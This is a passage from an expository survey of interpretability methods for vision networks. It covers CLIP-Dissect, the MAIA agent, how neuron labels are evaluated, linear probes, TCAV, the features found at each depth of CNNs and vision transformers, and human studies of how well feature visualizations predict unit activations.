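The measure of "best match" makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the last layer of ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, where each unit's correct label is the name of its class. With the 1,000 class names as candidates, cosine similarity found the right name for only 16% of the units, probably because it gives too much weight to images that hardly activate the unit. Their preferred measure found it for 95%. It is a refinement of

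score(t) = Σ log p(t|x) − λ log p(t)

where the sum runs over the images x that activate the unit most, and p(t|x) is the probability CLIP assigns to the word t for image x. The term p(t) estimates how well the word fits the top images of units in general, and λ sets how strongly the formula penalises such all-purpose words.

Suppose a unit has two top images, both of spaniels. CLIP gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 for each, and gives "spaniel" 0.4 and 0.3. On the first term alone, "dog" scores higher, at −1.39 against −2.12. But many units respond to dogs, so let p(t) be 0.1 for "dog" and 0.01 for "spaniel". With λ = 1, "dog" scores −1.39 + 2.30 = 0.91 and "spaniel" scores −2.12 + 4.61 = 2.49, so the method chooses "spaniel". The refined version replaces the fixed set of top images with the top 100, and gives slightly less weight to each image further down the list.

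The method labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. It could also name some concepts that its images did not contain. With a set of images that included no dogs, it found the exact breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed units in the last layer.

Labels for hidden units are harder to check because nobody knows the correct ones. Oikarinen and Weng judged CLIP-Dissect's labels to be a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. They note that averaging the activation map discards information about position, and that the method works only on images and concepts that CLIP handles well. They also note that a single word cannot describe a unit that responds to different things at different levels of activation. Like Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect leaves the unit unchanged, so it tests only whether the unit is active when the concept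 is present.

### Agents that run experiments

Labeling a unit from existing photographs can confuse things that usually appear together. If bow ties in the photographs always come with white shirts, a unit that responds to bow ties and one that responds to white shirts will have the same top images. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that can separate such cases by making new images. In MAIA, GPT-4V, a model that processes both text and images, calls a set of tools by writing short Python programs.

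MAIA often begins by retrieving the 15 photographs that activate the unit most. It forms a hypothesis from them, then tests it by generating images from text descriptions or editing existing images and measuring how the activation changes. For example, it can put a bow tie on a pet and on a child to check whether the wearer matters, or add antelope horns to a horse. It repeats this until it settles on a description.

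To test MAIA's descriptions, Rott Shaham and colleagues had a language model write seven image prompts for each one that should activate the unit if the description was right, and seven unrelated prompts. They did the same for descriptions from human experts and from MILAN, a system that captions the images that activate a unit most, without further experiments. They pooled the 42 prompts. For each description, another copy of the language model selected the seven prompts that fitted best and the seven that fitted worst, and an image generator produced the pictures. On units from three networks, the pictures selected for MAIA's descriptions activated the units more than those for MILAN's, and often about as much as those for the experts'.

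The team also built 85 artificial units with known behaviour, such as responding to trains or musical instruments, or to a dog only when it appears with a leash. Human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to the human experts' in 53%. MAIA still needed supervision. It sometimes tried to confirm its first idea or drew conclusions from too few images, and the image editor sometimes failed to remove an object or changed too much of the picture.

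*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools, and *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a compact version of MAIA, limited to 25 rounds, to label the features of sparse autoencoders.

MAIA's experiments provide better evidence of coactivation than photographs alone, but they change the image, not the unit. One application by Rott Shaham and colleagues comes closer to testing functional role. They took a network that had learned to associate four dog breeds with particular backgrounds, and asked MAIA which of 50 informative units responded to a breed regardless of background. A new classifier trained on only the 22 units MAIA chose was 83.7% accurate when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for 22 units chosen at random. The descriptions were therefore useful for changing behaviour, but the experiment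 measured how well a new classifier could use the units, not how the original network had used them.

### How accurate are the labels?

In many published tests, raters see the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the label fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that such a test cannot detect a label that is too broad. In the paper's example, a unit responds to pets, and the test set has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

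| Label | Active images that fit the label | Fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| Animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.5 |

The IoU is highest for the right label, "pet", because it counts both active images that don't fit the label and images that fit the label but don't activate the unit. Checking only the active images would give "animal" the same perfect score as "pet", and checking only the images that fit the label would give "dog" and "cat" perfect scores.

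Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks for any scoring method. They took a concept that matched a unit well and either deleted half of its labels at random or doubled the number by labelling random images with the concept. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 methods they tested passed, including IoU and ordinary correlation. Network Dissection therefore uses a sound measure, even if its cut-off is low. Tests that generate images from the label tend to favour labels that are too narrow. If a unit responds to all dogs, every generated spaniel will activate it, so "spaniel" will look right. Rott Shaham and colleagues' pooled prompts reduce this problem, but only if another description in the pool mentions other dogs.

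*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), by the same three researchers and a colleague, used correlation to compare labels on the full range of activations. The team took 100 random units from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of a vision transformer. For each label, raters marked which of 90 images showed the concept. Human error is a serious problem because most concepts are rare. In a pilot test, raters were wrong 13% of the time. At that rate, if a concept appears in one image in 1,000, they will mark about 130 images wrongly for each one that shows it. The team therefore chose more of the informative images and corrected for this in the calculation. They also combined the ratings with a rough estimate from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP.

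The correlation between whether a label applied to an image and how strongly the unit activated averaged 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for MAIA. The best method, Linear Explanations, which fits concepts to the whole range of a unit's activations rather than only the highest, reached 0.19. At a correlation of 0.2, the label accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. Rating errors probably lowered all the figures, and the study covered only late layers. Even so, the labels are far from enough to predict how a unit will respond to an arbitrary photograph. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that MAIA did worse than simpler methods because its descriptions were too specific to the top images and varied more in quality.

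They also expected agents to do better on sparse autoencoder features, which each tend to respond to one thing. There is no direct comparison yet, but *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) measured how well a model could predict the activations of such features on ten new images. For a standard sparse autoencoder, the average score ranged from 0.15 to 0.35, depending on the network and the dataset.

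Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found two problems with checking an agent's answer against an expert's. The expert's explanation can be subjective or incomplete, and the agent may reproduce published findings from memory. The agents they studied explain what components do within a circuit, a group of connected components that carry out a function together. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats labelling a unit as machine learning in reverse and uses this parallel to derive guarantees for when a label is faithful. The parallel also suggests testing a label on different images from those used to choose it.

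### Reading a concept from a whole layer

A layer may contain information about a concept even if no single unit tracks it. To look for such information, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the layer's activations as its input. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used probes of the form

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations and p the list of predicted probabilities. Training adjusts the probe's weights W and biases b but leaves the network itself unchanged. Because the probe can only compute weighted sums, it succeeds only if the information is easy to read.

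Alain and Bengio trained probes to predict the ImageNet class from successive layers of ResNet-50. The error on new images was 99% for a probe on the raw pixels, 94% after the first group of layers they measured, and 31% after the last. A weighted sum can extract the class more easily from the later layers, even though those layers compute everything from the pixels and so cannot contain more information about the photograph than the pixels do.

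Even an untrained network can make information easier to read. When Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A claim that training produced a representation therefore needs a comparison with the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. The probe also needs to be tested on new images, because a probe with millions of inputs can memorise its training examples.

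A probe does not show that any particular unit represents a concept. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, which mixed the 256 units into 256 new combinations without losing information. The number of distinct concepts that Network Dissection could match to a unit fell by 80%. A linear probe could do equally well before and after the rotation, because training can adjust its weights to undo it.

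### Information that is present but not used

Alain and Bengio describe a probe as a way to test whether a part of the model contains any information about some factor. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Suppose a layer has two units, h₁ and h₂, and the network computes its husky score as 4h₁ − 3h₂. Suppose also that 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is greater than 1 exactly when the photograph contains grass. A probe with weights 0.6 and 0.8 then detects grass perfectly, but adding any multiple of (0.6, 0.8) to (h₁, h₂) leaves the husky score unchanged.

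For a photograph with activations (2, 1), the probe's sum is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so there is grass, and the husky score is 8 − 3 = 5. To remove the grass information, subtract 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activations:

| | Activations | Probe's sum | Husky score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (2, 1) | 2 | 5 |
| After | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 5 |

The probe no longer detects grass, but the husky score is the same. The network uses both units, but in a combination that doesn't depend on the direction that tracks grass. This direction meets Freiesleben's coactivation condition but, for the husky score, fails his functional role condition.

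Testing whether a real network uses the information requires the same kind of intervention. The researcher removes the direction from the layer's activations, runs the rest of the network, and measures how the class scores change. Removing random directions of a similar size shows how much the scores change under an arbitrary disturbance. The researcher can also train a new probe after the removal. If it still finds the concept in another direction, unchanged scores are only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the concept.

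### Testing whether a concept affects the score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method that connects a probe's direction to the network's output. The user collects images of a concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector v has length 1 and points towards the concept, perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

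The next step is to measure how the score of a class, such as zebra, changes when the activations move slightly in this direction:

S(x) = (gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations) · v

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In the two-unit example, the gradient of the husky score is (4, −3) and the grass vector is (0.6, 0.8), so S = 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A concept with the vector (0.8, 0.6) would have S = 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4, so adding a little of that concept would raise the husky score.

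The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive:

TCAV = (number of images x in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of images in the class)

If S is positive for 45 of 50 zebra photographs, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.9. The score does not depend on the size of S, so a concept that raises every zebra score by a tiny amount has a TCAV score of 1.

Even a meaningless set of images produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, the test rejected "dotted" as a concept for zebras despite its high score. The concepts that passed included stripes for zebras and red for fire engines, but also an unwelcome association of "female" with aprons.

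This repetition matters because single scores can be unstable. In GoogLeNet, only an average and a weighted sum follow module 5b, so the gradient of a class score with respect to that module's output is the same for every photograph. Each concept vector therefore gives a TCAV score of either 0 or 1, and a different set of random images may flip it. *α-TCAV* (2026) identifies the all-or-nothing count of positive values as a source of large variation between runs.

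The choice of example images can also mislead. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange objects in the collection, the "basketball" vector may represent the color orange instead. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that a concept's vector can overlap with those of other concepts, depend on where the concept appears in the image, and have different effects in different layers.

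Kim and colleagues checked TCAV in a case where they could estimate what the network relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. The caption was always right for one network and often wrong for others. They tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network should do well only if it had relied on the object. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. For cucumbers, both the TCAV score for the object and the accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable.

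TCAV comes closer to testing functional role than Network Dissection, CLIP-Dissect or an ordinary probe, because it measures an effect on the output. But the caption experiment removed the concept from the picture and left the direction in the network, so it doesn't show that the concept affected the output through this direction. The gradient also doesn't predict what removing the direction would do. Suppose that c measures how strongly a layer registers stripes, and that the zebra score is 5 − ReLU(1 − c). At c = 2 the score is 5, and a small change in c makes no difference, so S is zero and the image counts against stripes in the TCAV score. Setting c to zero lowers the score to 4, so the network does use stripes for this photograph, but only ablation would reveal it.

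## What patterns have been found at each depth?

The usual summary is that a classifier detects edges in its first layers, then textures, then parts of objects, and finally whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus described an early version of this sequence in their eight-layer network. They took a random subset of channels from layers 2 to 5 and projected each channel's nine strongest activations back to the pixels. Layer 2 responded to corners and other combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to text and to textures such as mesh. Layer 4 was more class-specific, with channels for dog faces and birds' legs. Layer 5 responded to entire objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs, though one of its channels responded to grass.

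Zeiler and Fergus also trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer to recognise the objects in Caltech-256, a different collection of photographs. Accuracy was 25% for layer 1, 40% for layer 2, 46% for layer 3, 51% for layer 4, 66% for layer 5 and 72% for layer 7. Objects become recognisable gradually across the layers rather than suddenly at one of them.

### From textures to collages in GoogLeNet

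The appendix to *Feature Visualization* has a picture for every channel in GoogLeNet's nine modules. The table summarises what Olah and his co-authors saw in them and gives receptive fields calculated as before.

| Module | Receptive field (pixels wide) | What the pictures show |
|---|---|---|
| 3a | 59 | Textures |
| 3b | 91 | More complex textures, still very local |
| 4a | 171 | Complex patterns and some parts of objects, such as dogs' eyes |
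| 4b | 235 | Clearer parts and objects, such as billiard balls, and trees against sky and ground |
| 4c | 299 | Wheels, palm trees, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | 363 | Particular kinds of animal snout, and the first units that respond to several unrelated things |
| 4e | 427 | Particular animal species, turtle shells, and textures such as ice cream |
| 5a | 587 | Specific things such as candles and brass instruments, in pictures that are harder to interpret |
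| 5b | 715 | Mostly collages with no clear meaning |

The sequence holds up to about module 4c, which Olah and his co-authors recommend as the best place to start exploring. After that, the units become more specific but also more mixed, so "whole objects" is a poor description of the end of this network. One unit in module 4e responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Module 5b, whose averages directly determine the class scores, is the hardest to describe unit by unit.

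Olah's group later sorted all 1,056 units in modules 3a and 3b and the three convolutions before them into families of similar detectors. According to *Distill*, a Dynamically Typed newsletter item about this work, 85% of first-layer filters belong to two families. One detects lines or edges at various angles, and the other detects contrasts between colours.

Units in the second convolution also detect edges, but many respond regardless of which side is dark. In the third, about a quarter of the units detect longer lines, and others detect corners, tiny curves and textures. Module 3a adds larger curves, small circles, triangles and units that respond to the absence of colour. By module 3b there are more than a dozen families of units, including detectors for boundaries between objects, eyes, very small heads and partings in fur.

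This account of module 3b is more detailed than the "textures" of the earlier appendix, so the summary of a layer depends partly on how closely someone looks. Module 3b also still has simple colour detectors, and many of its units respond to some animal body part and to many other things. The group made up the families as working categories as it went along. It studied some units in great detail but many others for only a few minutes.

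### How mixed is each layer?

Pictures can show that a layer contains texture detectors, but we need a count to know how common they are. Bau and colleagues found that colours and textures dominated the first two of AlexNet's five convolutional layers, and that more objects and parts appeared in the fifth. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the same work, gives the counts for the AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The table counts only units for which raters accepted a human-written description.

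| Layer | Units with a valid description | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

From layer 1 to layer 5, colours and textures fall from 96% to 18% of the described units, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. The layers in between are very mixed. Layer 3 has 108 colour and texture units and 109 object units, so neither "textures" nor "objects" would describe the whole layer.

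Part units also do not dominate any layer. They first appear in layer 3, where object units already outnumber them eight to one, and no layer has more than 17 of them. Broden's categories may partly explain this, because an "object" in Broden need not have parts. Online results from MIT CSAIL, where Bau and colleagues worked, list the third-layer units that Network Dissection matched to a concept in a network trained on scenes. The list begins with nine units for "grass", seven for "tree" and several for "sky". Broden classes all three as objects, but a unit could detect grass from its colour and texture alone.

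The count cannot confirm the first step of the sequence either, because Broden has no labels for edges or curves. The evidence for edge detectors comes from the filters and from pictures of what the units respond to. The program's labels are also least reliable for the simpler patterns. Raters accepted 26% of its labels for texture units in layer 1 and 39% in layer 5, but 75% of its labels for object units in layer 5. Olah's group found a similar problem in module 3b of InceptionV1, where one unit's best match was "cat" although the unit seemed to detect whiskers pointing left.

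Between a quarter and a half of the units in each layer have no valid description. The proportion is higher when a program has to find the label. MIT CSAIL's results list matches for 101 of 384 units in the third layer, 102 of 256 in the fifth layer of a version saved later in training, and only 13 of 96 in the first layer of a network trained on ImageNet. The networks differ, so these figures don't form a single trend, but they do show that a typical statement about what a layer detects leaves out many of its units.

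### What carries over to vision transformers?

Researchers have found much the same order of patterns in vision transformers as in convolutional networks, even though a vision transformer could detect large patterns from the first layer on. The similarity begins at the first step, where filters convert each image patch into a vector. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the main components of these filters resembled a set of basic patterns for describing the fine structure within a patch.

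Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, used activation maximisation on the later layers. The pictures progressed from edges and textures to parts and then to objects. The method worked for the 3,072 inner units of each MLP block, but pictures for the attention block's keys, queries and values were mostly high-frequency noise. They suggest that these vectors, which have only 768 entries, hold too many features for each entry to represent just one.

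In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) counted the kinds of concept found at each depth of four transformers. They used CLIP-Dissect to label the 768 outputs of the MLP block in each of 12 layers. The transformers had the same architecture but were trained differently. One learned from labelled photographs, one (CLIP) from pictures with captions, and two (DINOv2 and MAE) from pictures alone. In all four, colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants became dominant in the late ones.

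The variety of labels also grew with depth, from fewer than 100 different labels in early layers to roughly twice as many in late layers. In the first layer of the transformer trained on labelled photographs, 19 units had the label "green", whereas a label in a late layer usually appeared only once or twice. Dorszewski and colleagues analysed ResNet-50 in the same way and found the same general order, but its middle layers had more texture units and fewer object units than those of the transformers.

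Dorszewski and colleagues kept a unit only if its label scored above the average for its layer. This left about 310 to 330 of the 768 units in every layer, however good or bad the labels were, so we can't tell from the results whether some layers are easier to describe than others. They also labelled the outputs of the MLP block, not its inner units. If Ghiasi and colleagues are right about crowding in short vectors, many of these outputs respond to several things, and the label may name only one of them.

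*Vision Transformer Visualization* (Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues, 2022) reports that a transformer's embeddings at "level 0" already carry rich semantic detail, unlike those of a convolutional network. This seems to contradict the sequence, but both can be true because the sequence concerns single units, and embeddings can contain information that no single unit represents.

Other differences are better established. Ghiasi and colleagues covered either the object or the background in ImageNet photographs and checked whether the correct class was still among the network's top five predictions. The table gives their normalised accuracies.

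| Network | Full image | Object only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT-B16) | 99.2% | 95.6% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 89.7% | 18.7% |

The transformer made better use of the background but performed better without it too. The team covered objects with rectangles, so some background remained in the "object only" pictures, which may have helped the transformer. Transformers also lost less accuracy than residual networks such as ResNet-50 when the team removed fine detail from the photographs. Two networks can therefore have the same order of patterns and still rely on different evidence.

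The last step of the sequence depends on how the model was trained. In a transformer trained with CLIP, Ghiasi and colleagues found a unit in layer 10 whose picture resembled skulls and tombstones, and which also responded to photographs of bloody weapons and zombies. Another unit responded to disco balls, speakers and a record player. The things each unit responded to look little alike but share a theme, death for the first unit and music for the second. The team did not find such units in transformers trained only to classify. In the CLIP model that Dorszewski and colleagues studied, about a quarter of the labelled units in late layers were labelled with activities, possibly because captions often describe what people are doing.

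### How much of the sequence follows from receptive field size?

In a convolutional network, the size of the receptive field explains the early patterns but can't alone explain the later ones. GoogLeNet's receptive field becomes larger than the photograph in module 4b, yet the patterns keep changing after that, from billiard balls to kinds of snout and then to particular species. The effective receptive field is smaller, so its growth could still contribute to these changes.

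Vision transformers provide a stronger test because every layer has access to the whole picture. Concepts appear in much the same order in them, so a small receptive field can't be necessary for that order. Dorszewski and colleagues suggest that complex concepts may need several nonlinear steps in sequence, such as the ReLU-like step in each MLP block. For instance, a detector for dogs on leashes may have to build on earlier detectors for dogs and for leashes.

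However, a trained transformer behaves more locally than its design requires. Ghiasi and colleagues mapped how strongly a unit in layer 5 responded to each patch of a photograph of a lizard on gravel. The unit was active on almost all the gravel patches and inactive on the lizard. Ghiasi and colleagues found similarly local responses in deep layers. Together with the growth in attention distance that Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured, this means that transformers also progress from local to wider information, but they learn to do so. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate the effects of size and depth.

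A large receptive field makes object detectors possible, but whether they develop depends on the training task. Bau and colleagues compared versions of AlexNet that were trained on different tasks but had the same architecture, and so the same receptive field in the fifth layer. Networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles, had many texture detectors in that layer but relatively few object detectors. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

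Dorszewski and colleagues saw a similar effect when they further trained three of their transformers to distinguish eight types of blood cell. The share of colours and textures rose, and the share of objects, animals and activities fell. Colour and shape matter more for this task than recognising everyday objects or animals.

The sequence also doesn't describe the order in which a network learns. Bau and colleagues followed AlexNet's fifth layer through training and found no sign that its units became texture detectors before they became object detectors. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Layers do learn at different speeds. Zeiler and Fergus found that the lower layers settled within a few passes through the training images, while the upper ones needed 40 to 50.

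### Is a layer a natural stage?

All these results describe the network one layer at a time, which assumes that a layer is a meaningful unit of processing. In GoogLeNet, the boundaries between layers partly reflect design choices. Module 3b applies filters of different sizes in parallel, so its channels have receptive fields from 59 to 91 pixels wide. The narrowest of these are no wider than the widest in module 3a.

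Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested the assumption by deleting layers from trained networks. Each module in a residual network adds its output to its input, so after a deletion the next module still receives everything the earlier modules contributed. The blocks of a vision transformer also add their output to their input. In VGG, by contrast, each layer's output replaces its input.

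Veit and colleagues deleted layers from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and did not retrain the networks afterward. Removing any one layer from a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Removing one of the 54 modules from a 110-layer residual network usually caused no noticeable change. The exceptions were the modules that shrink the grid, whose removal had a modest effect. The results were similar for a 200-layer residual network on ImageNet.

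Removing more modules raised the error gradually, from about 6% in the intact network to around 20% with ten modules gone. Veit and colleagues describe this as a slight drop in performance, although the error more than tripled. With 20 gone, performance dropped severely. The modules are therefore useful, but the network can usually do without any particular one.

Veit and colleagues explain this by counting paths. At each module, information can either pass through the calculation or skip it, so two modules give four paths and 54 give 2⁵⁴. Deleting d of n modules leaves this fraction of the paths that pass through exactly x modules:

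C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x modules from n. For n = 54 and d = 10, about 10% of the paths through ten modules survive, but only 0.035% of those through 27, the average length. The deletions thus mainly destroy long paths, and these seem to matter less. Nearly all of the gradient during training came from paths through 5 to 17 modules. A network trained with only 23 randomly chosen modules active at each step had an error of 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for ordinary training.

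The paths are not separate networks, though, because each module is nonlinear. Its response to the sum of two inputs generally differs from the sum of its responses to each. The number of paths that remain open doesn't measure how much each contributes to the answer.

Swapping modules tests even more directly whether their order matters. Veit and colleagues found that the error rose smoothly with the amount of reordering. If each module depended on the finished patterns of the one before it, moving a late module ahead of an early one should have ruined the result. However, they only swapped modules with compatible grid sizes and left the ones that shrink the grid in place. The experiment suggests that neighbouring modules gradually refine a shared set of activations, but it doesn't show whether the groups between two changes of grid size are real stages.

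Removing layers before training is a different test from removing them afterwards, because the remaining layers can learn to compensate. Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from their copy of AlexNet before training it. They counted an answer as wrong if the correct class was not among the five highest scores.

| Layers removed before training | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| 3 and 4 | 22.1% |
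| 6 and 7 | 22.4% |
| 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 50.1% |

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that having a minimum depth matters more than any individual section of the network. AlexNet detects many of its textures in layers 3 and 4, but a network trained without those layers still learned to classify almost as well.

In vision transformers, at least the last layer has a distinct role. Ghiasi and colleagues found that the patches kept their local information until that layer, where the activations became nearly uniform across the picture. To test this, they took a transformer that classified 84.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly and kept the class token apart from the patches in layers 1 to 11. In layer 12, they gave the token the same starting value for every photograph and let it exchange information with the patches. The network still classified 78.6% correctly, so the class token can collect most of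 what it needs in a single layer.

The final classifier, applied to individual patches instead of the class token, was right for 75.8% of photographs on average, even though it had never been trained on patches. After the last layer, nearly every patch contains enough information to classify the whole photograph. The last layer therefore works much like the averaging step after GoogLeNet's module 5b, except that the transformer learned to do this during training.

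## Do pictures of a unit predict what it does on ordinary images?

Much of the evidence about what each layer detects comes from people who looked at pictures of units and described what they saw. If such a picture conveys what a unit responds to, someone who studies it should be able to predict how the unit will respond to a new photograph. Researchers in Tübingen, Germany, have tested this in a series of experiments. The pictures helped participants make these predictions, but much less than the clarity of the best pictures might lead one to expect.

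### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) was the first study to measure how well people can predict the activations of units in the middle of a network. On each trial, participants saw up to nine reference images that activated one channel of GoogLeNet very strongly and up to nine that activated it very weakly. They also saw two new photographs, one from each end of the channel's activation range, and had to pick the one that activated it strongly. Random guessing would be correct half the time.

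In some trials the reference images were feature visualizations, made with the 2017 method of Olah and his colleagues. In others they were photographs, which Borowski and colleagues intended as a simple baseline. Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 channels. The second had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and covered 80 channels.

| Reference images | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
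|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (first experiment) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (second experiment) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong image only (second experiment) | 64% | 73% |

Without any reference images, participants in the first experiment scored close to 50%, so the synthetic images did help, but photographs helped more. With photographs, participants were also more confident in their correct answers and gave them about 3.7 seconds faster.

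Lay people did about as well as experts. Participants did slightly better on channels hand-picked for visualizations that looked easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant. This is some evidence against the suspicion that published pictures work only because researchers select the best ones. However, the experiment included only nine hand-picked channels, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

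One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the pictures are meant to explain how units behave on natural images. That is a good answer if the goal is to decide which kind of picture to show people. But when the reference pictures are photographs too, a high score doesn't prove that participants have identified the feature. If all nine reference photographs show dogs and one of the two new photographs shows a dog, a participant can choose correctly without knowing whether the channel responds to fur, snouts or ears.

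The task was also easy by design, because Borowski and colleagues wanted to measure the best possible performance. They drew the photographs from a collection of 50,000. The strongly activating photograph was always among the top 110 for the channel, and the weakly activating one was among the bottom 20. They warn that the results may not hold for less extreme photographs.

### Predicting what a covered patch will do

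Supporters of feature visualization have argued that it separates what causes a unit to respond from what often appears alongside the cause. In photographs, dogs' eyes usually appear with dogs' faces, but a synthetic image could show an eye alone. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph would affect a unit's response.

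They started with a photograph that strongly activated a channel of GoogLeNet and covered part of it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, which would cover about a sixth of a 224 by 224 picture. After trying every position, they kept two copies of the photograph, one with the square where it reduced the activation most and one with the square where it left the activation highest. The participant saw both copies and had to choose the one with the higher activation. If the channel responds to dogs' eyes, for example, someone who knows this should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

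Each of five groups of 50 online workers saw a different kind of reference image and answered 18 main trials. The two lead researchers also completed the trials in all five conditions, to estimate the best that people could do.

| Reference images | Online workers | Lead researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four feature visualizations | 67% | 68% |
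| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

The online workers predicted significantly better with any kind of reference image than with none, and the differences between kinds were not significant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the utility of an explanation as the accuracy of people's predictions with it minus their accuracy without it. The feature visualizations had a utility of 7 percentage points, compared with roughly 30 in the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues.

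People could reach 60% without references because some guessing rules work for many units. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered was right 63% of the time, and choosing the copy whose square hid the region with less contrast did equally well. These rules use no information about the unit, yet they scored within four points of people who had studied nine pictures of it. The lead researchers' scores make it unlikely that the online workers weren't trying.

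Accuracy was high for a few units, including one that apparently responded to yellow and black, but near or just above 50% for most. People tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, so some trials were hard because there was little difference to detect. A square of fixed size also cannot neatly cover an eye or a leg. These limitations make the low scores weaker evidence against the pictures, and they might also have hidden a small advantage of one kind of picture over another. But feature visualizations should have had a clear advantage in this task if they isolated the causes of a unit's activation as well as their supporters hoped.

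Like MAIA's experiments, this one changed the photograph, not the network, so even a perfect score would not show how the unit affected the class scores.

In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Wichmann, Brendel and Klein (2023) designed another matching task, with sets of natural images, to estimate the most that people could learn from feature visualizations. They concluded that the visualizations don't sufficiently explain what hidden units do.

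### Are newer networks easier to read?

Researchers had reason to hope that the problem would shrink as networks improved. A larger network has more units, so fewer of them may have to respond to several things. Networks trained on more images also make decisions more like people's, perhaps because they rely on more of the features people use. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by repeating the choice between two photographs for nine networks. The smallest was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a recent convolutional network with 89 million. The others included several residual networks, a vision transformer, and two networks trained with CLIP on 400 million captioned images.

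The study tested 84 randomly selected units from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. About 76,000 responses passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were slightly harder. Units in more accurate classifiers were no easier to interpret from photographs, and seemed harder to interpret from feature visualizations.

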